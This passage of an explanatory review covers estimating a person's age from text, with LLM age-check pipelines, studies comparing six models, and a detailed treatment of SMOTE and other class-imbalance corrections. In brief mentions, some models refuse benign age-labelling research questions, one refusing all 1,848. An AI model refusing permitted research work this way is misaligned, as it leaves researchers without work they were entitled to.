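Before estimating age, the system decides whether age inference is justified. A request qualifies only if it concerns the likely age, student stage or minor-related risk of a particular participant in the dialogue. A general discussion of education or a single school-related word is not enough. Zhang and colleagues tuned this step separately, on 480 requests. On the 192 they held back for testing, the tuned version caught 86% of the requests that called for an age check, up from 72%, and about 82% of the checks it started were justified. Misses at this step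 add to misses later. If the 86% rate also applied to dialogues with minors, a system whose classifier recognises 90% of them would catch only about 78% overall.

Once the check starts, Gemini receives the dialogue, some information about timing, and up to three similar cases from the training data. It must fill in a structured record of the clues pointing each way. Each piece of direct evidence must be a short exact or near-exact quotation that a reviewer can find in the dialogue. Other people's circumstances, school memories and quoted material do not count as evidence about the speaker. A school assignment or a stable adult responsibility outweighs moods and family conflict, which count only when several signs agree and nothing stronger contradicts them. The similar cases are only a consistency check, and Gemini may not copy their labels or details into the record.

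A second model, DeepSeek-V3, received the system's errors on the tuning data and proposed edits to the instructions. A program accepted an edit only if F1 did not fall and no protected behaviour broke. Over three runs, it accepted 11 of 25 proposals.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with that of a direct prompt to the same Gemini model. The direct prompt already included instructions for tying clues to the speaker. They also trained two smaller models, a Chinese version of the text encoder RoBERTa and the content-safety model Aegis-Guard. The table shows their published rates, averaged over three runs, as approximate numbers of people.

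| System | F1 for minors | Missed minors (of 833) | False flags (of 832 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese RoBERTa, trained | 0.65 | 303 | 256 |
| Aegis-Guard, trained | 0.66 | 393 | 51 |
| Gemini, direct prompt | 0.86 | 98 | 149 |
| Full system | 0.92 | 80 | 52 |
| Full system before DeepSeek's edits | 0.90 | 89 | 82 |
| Full system without similar cases, timing and scenario information | 0.89 | 64 | 118 |
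| Full system without the quotation rule | 0.90 | 116 | 43 |

The main gain over the direct prompt is that false flags fell by about two-thirds. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement in F1 came from the procedure itself, before DeepSeek edited anything. The last two rows show that the parts of the system have different effects. Similar cases and timing mostly keep the system from flagging adults who resemble students, and removing them let it find 16 more minors but added 66 false flags. The quotation rule mostly helps to find minors, perhaps because it makes the model collect faint clues scattered over several turns.

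The trained models look worse here than they would in a fairer comparison, because they learned from dialogues that reveal the speaker's stage of life and were tested on dialogues that hide it. Half of the test speakers are minors, so labelling everyone a minor would give an F1 of 0.67, slightly above both models' scores. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks minors above adults across all thresholds, was 0.82 for RoBERTa and 0.84 for Aegis-Guard, compared with 0.88 for the direct prompt and 0.96 for the full system. The trained models had learned something useful about age, but their thresholds fit the new kind of dialogue poorly.

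The 0.92 is optimistic for real use for two reasons. A generator that has to portray a teenager includes hints of age that the classifier can detect, while a real 15-year-old may chat for weeks without giving any. Minors also make up half of the test, a far higher share than a general service would have.

Fifty adults aged 20 to 30 also judged 40 of the test dialogues, chosen to include many difficult ones. They were right 72.6% of the time on average. Their accuracy was 83% on the easy dialogues but 55%, which is close to guessing, on five near the border between minor and adult. The system's three runs got 60.0%, 77.5% and 65.0% of the same 40 dialogues right, so two of the three did worse than the average reader. The readers' majority vote was right on 33 of the 38 dialogues where there was a majority. Forty dialogues are too few to rank people against the system, but the results suggest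 that much of its overall score comes from cases that people would also find easy.

### Three exam answers and six models

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used real writing from only three students, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male. They had answered an extra-credit question on a community-college biology exam: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old called happiness "a concept that has numerous interpretations" and was content with life but unsure whether he was happy. The 28-year-old mentioned having a home, food and a car, and the 45-year-old wanted hockey season tickets.

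Lee gave all three answers to six models and asked them to match each answer to one of the three writers' ages and genders, in 1,081 sessions across several versions of the task. In the basic version, Lee did not tell the models where the answers came from, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The table's last column shows how well a model's confidence tracked its correctness over four versions of the task. A value near 1 means the model was confident mainly when right, and a negative value means it tended to be more confident when wrong.

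| Model | All answers matched correctly | 17-year-old's answer matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated with no list | Average confidence | Confidence–correctness correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 92% | 26% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 71% | 33% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 50% | 17% | 64% | about 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 19% | 0% | 73% | −0.21 |
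| GPT-4o | 25% | 19% | 0% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 10% | 0% | 88% | about 0 |

The three weakest models usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, mistaking its formal, hedged prose for an adult's. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this mistake, and GPT-5.6 Sol made it half the time.

Every model scored lower on the teenager's answer without the list of candidates. Lee counted an open estimate as correct if the model's range included 17 or its single figure was within three years of 17. This standard is loose for detecting minors, since an estimate of 20 would pass. The list showed that one writer was 17, so the models could find the right match partly by ruling out the other two candidates, but a chatbot company has no such list.

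Small changes to the prompt affected accuracy substantially. Describing the answers as coming from a community-college biology final cut Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%, although the description was true. Adding a sentence pointing out that writers may adapt their style to their audience, such as a student writing for a teacher, raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 63% to 84% and Claude Fable 5 to 100%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to assign any labels in 15 sessions, 12 of which mentioned the biology final.

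Some products send low-confidence cases to a human reviewer and act on the rest. Lee's correlations suggest that this could backfire with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, whose confidence was slightly higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed far more between models than between one model's right and wrong answers. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for the human readers in Zhang and colleagues' study, who were right 55% of the time at their lowest reported confidence and 79% at their highest.

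Three texts are enough to show that several 2026 models misjudge a writer's age repeatedly and confidently, but not how often this happens across writers. Running more sessions only measures how consistently a model misjudges the same three people. Lee also chose the texts because they go against the stereotype, with the youngest writer the most formal and the oldest the most casual. A random sample of teenagers would include many who fit that stereotype. The correlations have the same limit, because they largely reflect which of the three texts each model gave confident estimates for.

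Lee did not test human readers, and the teenager's answer is under 60 words, so people might have failed too. The signed originals are lost, so the recorded ages are the only evidence of who wrote what.

### Real text with known ages

In larger tests on real text, the results of current methods fall somewhere between those of these two studies. Yang and colleagues collected 263 American users of X who had posted about their own birthdays, and removed the birthday posts before asking GPT-5 to choose among six age bands. The majority baseline is 24%, the share of users in the largest band.

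| Information given to GPT-5 | Correct band | Within one band |
|---|---|---|
| Username and display name | 35% | 77% |
| Plus the profile description | 44% | 80% |
| Plus one post | 51% | 86% |
| Plus two more posts | 52% | 86% |

The first post helped much more than the next two. But three posts are a tiny sample, and a longer history can add clues that they lack. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the whole Reddit histories of 208 users, 93,591 comments in total. They took ages from the tags users attach to their names, and deleted comments that stated an age or sex outright. The system got the age right for 80.8% of users. That figure is not comparable with Yang and colleagues' 52%, because Khan and colleagues accepted near misses and any compatible range, such as "20 to 35" for a 30-year-old.

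A further problem with testing on public text is that the model may have seen it in training. *Beyond Length* (2026) reports that Gemini estimated children's ages from their utterances with an average error of about one year, but warns that the models may have seen the data before. The utterances came from CHILDES, a long-established collection of child speech. Tests on the Spoken BNC2014 or the blog corpus could have the same problem.

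Age labels can also be unreliable. In *SPARC*, language models did little better than chance at telling whether two podcast speakers were of similar age. Software had assigned the age groups based on the speakers' voices, and human annotators agreed with it on age in only 64% of the recordings they checked, so some of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

None of these tests measures both how often a model mistakes minors for adults and how often it mistakes adults for minors, and both matter for detecting minors. Stewart and colleagues included only children, and Yang and colleagues included only adults.

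### Cost, explanations and stability

A language model takes less preparation than a trained classifier but more computation to run. Tang needed several hundred speakers of known age to train a classifier. Once trained, the linear SVM needs at most 75,000 multiplications per person (15,000 for each of five age groups), however long the transcript. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each word it processes.

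A user's post history can also be too long for a model to accept at once. When Khan and colleagues tried the direct prompt that Robin Staab and three colleagues introduced in 2024, it failed on seven of the 208 Reddit users for this reason. A more elaborate method, which used several model calls per person, completed only 144 users. Khan and colleagues' system completed all 208 because it processes each post once and stores the clues as a network of linked facts. It was less accurate than the direct prompt on the users that all three methods could handle, at 85.3% against 94.8% for age and sex together.

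Large language models need more computation than trained classifiers but are not always much more accurate. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found that a 70-billion-parameter model had a weighted F1 of 0.51 for age on donated ChatGPT histories, compared with 0.48 for a trained classifier. A service with millions of users could run a trained classifier on everyone and send only the unclear cases to a language model, though none of these studies tried that.

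A linear classifier calculates its score directly from its coefficients, so anyone can list the words that produced it, even if they are unhelpful words such as "shed". A language model's explanation is easier to follow but may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. When Lee revealed the true ages, DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model's. In separate sessions, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six models.

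Quotations are easier to check than explanations. Zhang and colleagues' system lets a reviewer see whether the person wrote the quoted words and whether they support the conclusion, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on them. Khan and colleagues tested that by deleting the cited posts and rerunning the whole analysis for 30 users the system had been right about. It was still right 73% of the time, against 88% when they deleted the same number of random posts. The cited posts mattered, but in most cases the remaining posts held enough other clues to age. Deleting the few posts that such a system quotes would therefore usually not hide a person's age from it.

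A trained classifier gives the same text the same score for as long as its owner keeps the file, even as people's language changes, but a provider can change or retire a language model that a company rents. In May 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview while Stewart and colleagues were collecting data. The replacement refused all 1,848 of their yes-or-no questions about age, so a product that treated a refusal as "adult" would have let every child through. Zhang and colleagues recorded the name of the Gemini model they used, but Google's service did not return an identifier for the exact version, so nobody can be sure of rerunning that version.

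Answers from a single model version can also conflict. Stewart and colleagues asked whether each child was over 13 and whether the child was over 18, and 264 of 8,340 pairs of answers put the child over 18 but not over 13. They recommend recording the model and date of every test and repeating the tests on a schedule. For text, that means keeping a fixed set of conversations from minors and adults of known age and retesting on it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

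## Correcting for uneven age groups with SMOTE and its alternatives

Corpora such as the Spoken BNC2014 have many speakers in their twenties and very few children. A classifier trained on such data tends to miss speakers in the small groups, so researchers often balance the groups before training. The best-known method is SMOTE, which Nitesh Chawla and three colleagues introduced in 2002 and Tang used. In most recent tests, methods that need less computation worked about as well, but nearly all of these tests used tables of medical, financial or similar measurements rather than text.

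### Why small groups lose out

Suppose that 30 people in the training data talk in much the same way, and that 10 of them are teenagers and 20 are young adults. (This example and the speaker counts below are invented.) A linear SVM that separates teenagers from everyone else has to give all 30 about the same score, *s*. For any *s* between −1 and 1, the penalties add up to

10 × (1 − *s*) + 20 × (1 + *s*) = 30 + 10*s*,

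which is lowest at *s* = −1. The SVM therefore classes all 30 as non-teenagers. It is working correctly, because every error costs the same and this choice makes the fewest errors, but it misses all ten teenagers.

Imbalance causes this problem only where the groups overlap, as age groups do, especially neighbouring ones. If teenagers and young adults shared no vocabulary, the SVM could separate them no matter how few teenagers there were.

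Small groups also give poor estimates of how their members talk. If the data include eight children and two of them mention a dentist, "dentist" looks like a strong sign that a speaker is a child. The problem grows with the number of features, because more words will match a small group by chance. Blagus and Lusa (2010), in *Class prediction for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, found that the bias towards the larger class was worse when there were far more variables than samples. In their simulations with 1,000 variables and 80 training samples, reported in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data* (2013), uncorrected classifiers put most new cases in the larger class even when the class labels were random. Text data also have many more variables than samples. Tang's classifier, for example, had far more words than training speakers.

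### The SMOTE rule on two speakers

SMOTE adds invented members to a small group. It picks a real member, *x*ᵢ, and finds the five members of the same group whose vectors are closest. It chooses one of the five at random, *x*ⱼ, and places a new point somewhere on the straight line between the two:

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + λ(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The new point gets the group's label, and the process repeats until the group is as large as the researcher wants.

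If the TF-IDF value for "mummy" is 0.80 for one child and 0 for another, and λ is 0.25, SMOTE gives the synthetic example a value of 0.80 + 0.25 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.60.

| Word | Child A | Child B | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| mummy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| chocolate | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| yeah | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Length of vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

SMOTE's blend of two children's transcripts describes a speaker who uses both children's words, each at a reduced rate. No real transcript corresponds to it. The blend can't contain a word that neither child said, so SMOTE never adds vocabulary to a group. It also contains more different words than either child's transcript, as if the invented child had talked for longer.

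The blend's vector is shorter than either parent's. Two vectors of length 1 always give a blend of length

√(1 − 2λ(1 − λ)(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is their cosine similarity, the sum of the products of their values. Here *c* is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. If the children had no words in common, a blend halfway between them would have a length of only 0.71. Every real speaker has a vector of length 1, so SMOTE produces points that no real speaker could occupy. Rescaling the blends to length 1 would fix this, but they would no longer lie on the line between their parents.

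Blends also vary less than real people. Blagus and Lusa showed that with many variables, SMOTE keeps a group's average but cuts the variance of the new points to two-thirds of the original. If the two parents are independent with variance *v*, a blend has variance ((1 − λ)² + λ²)*v*, and the multiplier of *v* averages 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 over all values of λ.

In a conversation corpus, the nearest neighbours may be two siblings recorded in the same conversation. Blending them with SMOTE reinforces the topic of that conversation. If an age group has only seven members, each member's five nearest neighbours make up most of the group.

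### What the blends add to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, SMOTE turns out to be close to giving the rare group extra weight. A linear score is a weighted sum of word values, so a blend's score is the same blend of its parents' scores:

score(*x*_new) = (1 − λ) score(*x*ᵢ) + λ score(*x*ⱼ).

The SVM's penalty for a child is max(0, 1 − score). This function is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. It follows that

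penalty(*x*_new) ≤ (1 − λ) penalty(*x*ᵢ) + λ penalty(*x*ⱼ).

The right-hand side is the loss added by giving the first parent an extra weight of 1 − λ and the second an extra weight of λ, instead of adding a child. A child therefore never adds more loss than this reweighting would.

If both parents score below 1, the blend is exactly equivalent to extra weight on the parents. The methods differ when one parent is easy to classify and the other is hard. Suppose one parent scores 2, with no penalty, and the other scores 0, with a penalty of 1. The point halfway between them scores 1 and has no penalty, whereas putting half a unit of weight on each parent would give a penalty of 0.5. In this case SMOTE puts less pressure on the classifier to get the hard parent right than weighting would.

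If a linear SVM puts every real training speaker on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size, it does the same for every SMOTE blend, so adding blends doesn't change the classifier. This is more likely with thousands of word features and a few hundred speakers, although at ordinary settings of *C* many speakers will still fall inside the margin, where extra weight has an effect.

The argument concerns the penalty for errors in training, so it does not prove that SMOTE and weighting will do equally well on new speakers. Giving a hard case less influence could even help if the "child" is really a parent whose words the transcriber mislabeled. The argument also does not cover decision trees or neural networks, whose scores are not weighted sums of word values.

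In Blagus and Lusa's simulations with 1,000 variables, SMOTE made almost no difference to the SVM or to most other classifiers. The exception was the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by its most similar training cases. On one breast cancer dataset, with 22,283 gene measurements from 247 patients, a version using five neighbours recognised 26.5% of the rare class without correction and 98.4% after SMOTE, but its accuracy on the common class fell from 97.2% to 13.2%. SMOTE's synthetic cases are blends of real ones and vary less. With so many variables, they lie closer than real cases to almost any new case, so the classifier assigned nearly everyone to the rare class. Moving its cut-off instead, without synthetic cases, gave 70.6% accuracy on the rare class and 78.9% on the common class.

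### Alternatives to SMOTE

The alternatives are easiest to compare on one training set. This invented one has 400 speakers in Tang's five age groups.

| Age group | Speakers | Share | Balanced class weight | Blends needed to reach 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 15 | 3.75% | 5.33 | 145 |
| 13–19 | 45 | 11.25% | 1.78 | 115 |
| 20–35 | 160 | 40% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 36–55 | 100 | 25% | 0.80 | 60 |
| 56+ | 80 | 20% | 1.00 | 80 |

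**Random oversampling** copies speakers from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It adds as many rows as SMOTE, but every row describes a real person. **Random undersampling** discards speakers from the larger groups. Here it would leave 15 in each group, or 75 of the 400 speakers, which is very few for estimating the effect of thousands of words.

**Class weighting** keeps the same speakers but multiplies the penalty for each one by a group weight, usually the total number of speakers divided by the product of the number of groups and the group's size. For the children, the weight is 400 ÷ (5 × 15) = 5.33. An error on a child then counts about 11 times as much as an error on someone aged 20 to 35.

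Weighting changes which speakers the SVM misclassifies, but it can't separate people who talk alike. With the weights in the table, the loss for the earlier group of 10 teenagers and 20 young adults would be 17.8 × (1 − *s*) + 10 × (1 + *s*), which is lowest at *s* = 1. The SVM would now class all 30 as teenagers, correcting its 10 earlier errors but misclassifying the 20 young adults it had classified correctly.

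**Moving the threshold** changes how the classifier turns scores into labels, without changing its training. With two groups, this means lowering the score needed to label someone as a member of the rare one. With five, the operator can divide each predicted probability by the group's share of the training data and pick the group with the largest result. Suppose a speaker gets 0.45 for ages 20–35, which make up 40% of the training data, and 0.30 for ages 13–19, which make up 11.25%. The results are 0.45 ÷ 0.40 = 1.1 and 0.30 ÷ 0.1125 = 2.7, so the label changes from 20–35 to 13–19.

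**Regression on years**, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, has no groups to balance. Uneven data still affects it, because a model trained on few ten-year-olds tends to pull its estimates for them towards the average age. The researcher can weight rare ages more heavily, or use people held back from training to set the cut-off between age groups.

**Generating text** is the only one of these methods that can add words nobody in the corpus used. A language model can write as many children's conversations as the researcher asks for, but the classifier then learns how the language model portrays children. If that portrayal is a stereotype, the added text could make the classifier worse at recognising a formal 17-year-old like the one in Lee's study. Researchers can only find out by testing the classifier on real speakers.

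Some learning methods also work better on uneven groups than others. Complement naive Bayes, for example, estimates each group's word statistics from everyone outside the group, so even a small group's estimates are based on plenty of text. Peersman, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic User Profiling in Darknet Markets*, compared it with eight other methods on 29,152 social media posts and similar texts, 39% of them by people aged 18 to 24 and 7% by people of 50 or over. Complement naive Bayes had the best overall F1, 59.5%, against 34.4% for random guessing in proportion to group size. But the best F1 that any method reached was 71.0% for ages 18 to 24 and only 26.3% for people of 50 or over. Part of this gap is due to the older group's smaller share of the texts, since random guessing scored 39.2% on the younger group and 6.4% on the older one.

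### Restoring the probabilities after balancing

Balancing makes a classifier overestimate how common the rare group is. Someone who trains on half minors and half adults gets probabilities that are right for a population where half the people are minors. Let *s* be the predicted probability, τ the rare group's share of the training data and π its true share. The corrected probability is

*p* = *s*(π/τ) ÷ [*s*(π/τ) + (1 − *s*)(1 − π)/(1 − τ)].

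Suppose minors make up 50% of the training data but their true share is 10%, and the classifier gives someone a score of 0.60 for being a minor. The first term is 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the second is 0.40 × 1.8 = 0.72, so *p* is 0.12 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.14. The person is probably an adult, despite the 60% score.

The formula also shows why balancing and moving the threshold have such similar effects. A score of 0.50 from the balanced classifier corresponds to a true probability of 0.10, so training on balanced data and flagging everyone above 0.50 is much the same as training on the original data and flagging everyone above 0.10.

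In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found errors of about the predicted size when they simulated logistic regression with SMOTE, random oversampling and random undersampling. When 10% of cases belonged to the rare class, the formula implies that balancing multiplies the predicted odds by nine, an increase of 2.2 on a logarithmic scale. They measured a typical increase of at least 2.1. For a rare class of 1%, the formula gives 4.6 and they measured at least 4.5. Models without correction were almost exactly right on average.

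The formula assumes that balancing changed only the sizes of the groups. Copying or deleting people at random does this, but SMOTE doesn't, because its blended examples differ from real group members. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the formula corrected the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities that SMOTE distorts. It uses people held back from training, with age groups in their natural proportions, to learn how the model's scores relate to true frequencies. Platt scaling, for example, does this by fitting an S-shaped curve. In Liu's tests on five datasets, this cut the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency from 0.061 after SMOTE to 0.021. A linear SVM needs a similar step even without SMOTE, because its raw score is not a probability.

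Class weights also distort probabilities. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review from 2025, lists imbalance correction among the methodological problems in its field, citing, for example, a model whose developers gave people who died by suicide 124 times the weight of everyone else. Class weights barely affected calibration in Liu's tests, but Liu used only random forests and gradient boosting. A fully grown random forest splits the data until nearly every final branch holds a single class, so the weights have little effect.

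### What Tang's results reveal about SMOTE

Tang reports no run without SMOTE, so the paper doesn't show whether SMOTE contributed to the SVM's 73% accuracy. Tang also doesn't give the number of neighbours SMOTE used or the size of each group after oversampling.

Tang reports that the classifier still did best on young adults and often misclassified people in other groups. Tang attributes this to the median speaker age of 34, which favours the young-adult group, but balancing should have removed that advantage. A likelier reason is that SMOTE evens out the number of rows without adding real speakers. In the invented training set above, the 160 "children" would still have only the vocabulary of the 15 real ones. Young adults also have neighbouring groups on both sides, so the classifier tends to label both borderline teenagers and borderline adults as young adults.

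The lexical features produced a stranger result. With these alone, logistic regression and the linear SVM scored exactly as if they had labelled everyone a young adult. The reported figures follow if young adults were 42 of 106 test speakers:

- Accuracy is 42 ÷ 106 = 0.3962.
- Precision is 0.3962 for young adults and zero for the four other groups, so the average weighted by group size is 0.3962 × 0.3962 = 0.1570.
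- F1 for young adults is 2 × 0.3962 ÷ 1.3962 = 0.5675, and weighting it by group size gives 0.2249.

This outcome is normal for a classifier with weak features and unbalanced training data, but it is surprising after balancing. When each age group makes up a fifth of the training data, such a classifier should spread its predictions across the groups or favor an arbitrary one. Both models instead predicted young adults, the largest group before balancing.

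SMOTE may have been missing from these runs, or the features may be the cause. Vocabulary variety, for example, falls as a person talks for longer, so it partly measures how much somebody said, and the models with straight boundaries could have failed on it in an odd way. Random forest and gradient boosting did spread their predictions across the groups on the same features, with an accuracy of 0.30, but both often do so without balancing. The figures do not establish that Tang skipped SMOTE, that SMOTE failed, or that anything went wrong in the runs on TF-IDF features. Printing the number of training rows in each group before each run would show whether SMOTE had been skipped.

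The same 0.3962 also shows that Tang's test speakers kept their natural proportions, which is a strength of the study. Young adults make up two-fifths of the test set, but each group would make up about a fifth if Tang had balanced the whole dataset before splitting it.

### Resampling before the split

Many researchers make the mistake of applying SMOTE before they set aside test data, which inflates their results. Suppose somebody applies it to all 15 children in the invented dataset and then sets aside a random fifth of the rows for testing. Each of the 145 blends has two parents, so an average child is a parent of about 19 blends, about 15 of which will be in the training set. If that child is in the test set, the classifier has already trained on about 15 points that contain part of the child's vocabulary. Some of the children in the test set will also be blends, which are easy to recognise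 because their parents are in the training data.

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, randomly sampled 300 of the 14,738 papers in their search that apply resampling to a practical problem. Of the 110 confirmed applications whose full text they obtained, 46 had resampled before splitting the data. After adjusting for publication dates, they estimate that 37% of all such applications do this, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. They also cite a 2021 investigation of research on predicting premature birth, which found more than 20 studies whose nearly perfect scores fell sharply once the investigators split the data before resampling.

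To keep test data from leaking into training, a researcher splits the speakers first and applies SMOTE only to the training part. In cross-validation, where each part of the data serves once as the test set, this means running SMOTE again on each new training set. The rarity factors in TF-IDF should also be computed from the training speakers alone.

Sharing a balanced dataset can cause a different kind of leak. Every synthetic record that SMOTE creates lies on a line between two real records. Ganev and colleagues (2026), whose work Intharah and colleagues summarise, used this to separate real records from synthetic ones without error. From synthetic records alone, they recovered 85% of the real rare-class records on average. In age data the rare class is often children, so sharing synthetic records can reveal how real children talk.

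### Larger comparisons of SMOTE with other corrections

Three measures recur in these studies. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random member of the rare class a higher score than a random member of the other class, so it measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. G-mean is the geometric mean of the shares of each class that the classifier gets right at one threshold. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

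Intharah and colleagues tested SMOTE with six learning methods on 110 datasets. It did better than no resampling in 83.5% of the comparisons by G-mean but in only 49.7% by ROC-AUC, and it worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 comparisons. SMOTE mostly shifted the boundary between classes and left the ranking of cases about as good as before. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold on the training data gave a better G-mean than SMOTE.

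The ovarian cancer data of van den Goorbergh and colleagues are one example of this effect. With a threshold of 0.5 and no correction, logistic regression correctly identified 31% of the malignant tumours and 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data by any of their three methods, or lowering the threshold to 0.19, raised the figure for malignant tumours to between 69% and 75% and lowered the figure for benign ones to between 74% and 78%. ROC-AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

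Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended these simulations to other machine-learning methods. Intharah and colleagues report that uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as corrected ones in every scenario, and that recalibration could not always repair the corrected models. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, checked the pattern on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. None of the three balancing methods systematically improved ranking, and calibration got worse.

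Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared seven learning methods on 73 datasets and got more mixed results. Balancing helped weaker methods but not the strongest ones, such as CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Among the weaker methods, the SVM's average F1 rose from 0.366 to 0.483 with SMOTE and to 0.475 with random copies.

That SVM result matters for age classifiers, since Tang's best model was an SVM, but it doesn't show that the SVM needed new data. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tuned the threshold of every other method but left the SVM's alone because, they said, it outputs only labels. However, a linear SVM does produce a score, and the cut-off on that score can be moved. The SVM's ROC-AUC rose only from 0.825 to 0.836, so most of the gain in F1 probably came from a better cut-off.

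| Source | Effect of SMOTE on ranking (ROC-AUC) | Effect of SMOTE on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| van den Goorbergh and colleagues | no gain | strongly overestimated the rare class |
| Andersen and colleagues | down by about 0.01 | Brier score worse |
| Liu | 0.850 to 0.867 | calibration error 0.052 to 0.061 |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor, SVM | 0.825 to 0.836 | not a probability model |
| Elor and Averbuch-Elor, CatBoost | 0.889 to 0.887 | slightly worse |
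| Intharah and colleagues | better in 49.7% of comparisons | Brier score worse in 470 of 636 |

Liu is the most favourable to SMOTE of the 2026 calibration studies, and considers its small loss of calibration usually worth accepting. Undersampling harmed calibration much more, raising the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set that undersampling left, about 50 cases, because another sample of that size gave nearly the same error. But that sample was also balanced, so the test cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing.

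### How far this evidence applies to text

Little of this research used text. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024) deliberately excluded it. On 13 tabular datasets, the paper found that leaving the classes unbalanced was competitive with ten rebalancing methods in most cases. It also proved that SMOTE with five neighbours produces points ever closer to the originals as the rare class grows. The typical distance between a synthetic point and the original it was built from shrinks in proportion to (*K*/*n*)^(1/*d*), for *K* neighbours, *n* rare cases and *d* variables. With 5 neighbours, 15 children and 15,000 words as variables, that factor is 0.9999, so the synthetic points would not be near-copies. This objection to SMOTE applies to large datasets with few variables.

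They also found that SMOTE places few points near the outer edge of a group, because its blends fall between existing members. This result is more relevant to age, because Tang's classifier makes most of its errors near such edges.

The evidence closest in shape to text features comes from other data with many variables and few cases. On Blagus and Lusa's gene data, undersampling helped SVMs, random forests and penalised logistic regression more than SMOTE did, and moving the cut-off helped even more. In a smaller test by Intharah and colleagues on five high-dimensional datasets, SMOTE beat no resampling in 24 of 30 comparisons by G-mean, but in only 9 by a ranking measure focused on the rare class. Gene measurements differ from word counts because every gene has a value for every patient, while most people never use most words. These results therefore make it doubtful that SMOTE helps with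 TF-IDF features, but they don't settle the question.

Neural networks such as BERT need a different approach because they learn their own features. Intharah and colleagues describe research on images in which it worked better to train the network on data in its natural proportions and then retrain only the last layer on balanced data. A BERT-based age classifier could be trained the same way, but this is also untested in the studies described here.

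### Where SMOTE has a case

SMOTE can help when the decision threshold can't be changed, for instance because an old system accepts only final labels. Elor and Averbuch-Elor recommend balancing the classes in that situation, and they found that with strong classifiers, randomly duplicating examples from the smaller age groups works as well as SMOTE.

There is also some evidence that oversampling helps weaker classifiers rank cases better. Kovács (2019) compared 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets, and Intharah and colleagues report that the average ROC-AUC of an SVM rose from 0.857 without oversampling to 0.900 with SMOTE. A changed threshold can't explain that gain. But Kovács did not test class weighting, which might have produced the same gain. Intharah and colleagues also summarise a benchmark by Liu and Luo (2026), which found resampling more competitive when there are several classes,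 as there usually are in age prediction, than when there are two.

In *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how far the error measured on SMOTE's synthetic cases can differ from the error on the true rare class. They also proved a performance guarantee for kernel classifiers trained on such cases. These results show that training on synthetic cases can be sound, but they do not compare it with class weighting.

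SMOTE suits age data best when each speaker is described by a few numerical features, such as sentence length, hesitation rate and vocabulary variety. A synthetic speaker halfway between two children on these measures is a plausible child. SMOTE also reduced the bias of most classifiers in Blagus and Lusa's simulations with only five variables. A blend of two vectors with 15,000 word features each is harder to interpret, and it helps a linear SVM little more than class weights would.

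### A fair test on age data

A fair test would run each classifier in at least five versions on the same speakers: with no correction, class weights, a tuned threshold, randomly duplicated examples, and SMOTE. It should include a linear SVM and at least one stronger method, because balancing affects them differently. Intharah and colleagues found class weighting among the methods compared in only one of 71 studies.

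In each split, all speakers from the same recording should be in the same set, and balancing and tuning should use only the training set. Each version should also get the same number of tuning attempts. In 35 of those 71 studies, the researchers chose settings using results on the evaluation data, and one team tried 294 configurations of its own method but only two of SMOTE.

The results should include precision and recall for each age group, a ranking measure, and calibration if anyone will use the probabilities. Tang's table gives only averages weighted by group size, which would barely change if results for children improved. The researcher should also name the main measure before running any experiments.

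The number of real people in the smallest group limits what any such test can show. With 15 children, a test set of one-fifth holds three, and finding one more of them raises recall by 33 percentage points. Cross-validation tests every child once, so each child changes recall by about seven points. Even then, suppose SMOTE finds nine of the 15 and class weighting finds seven of the same nine. If the two methods were equally good, both disagreements would favor the same method half the time. For a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, SMOTE would have to find six children that class weighting missed, and miss none that class weighting found. A corpus with too few children for that can't justify choosing SMOTE over class weights, which take one line of code and add no synthetic speakers.

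## Working out what an accuracy figure is worth

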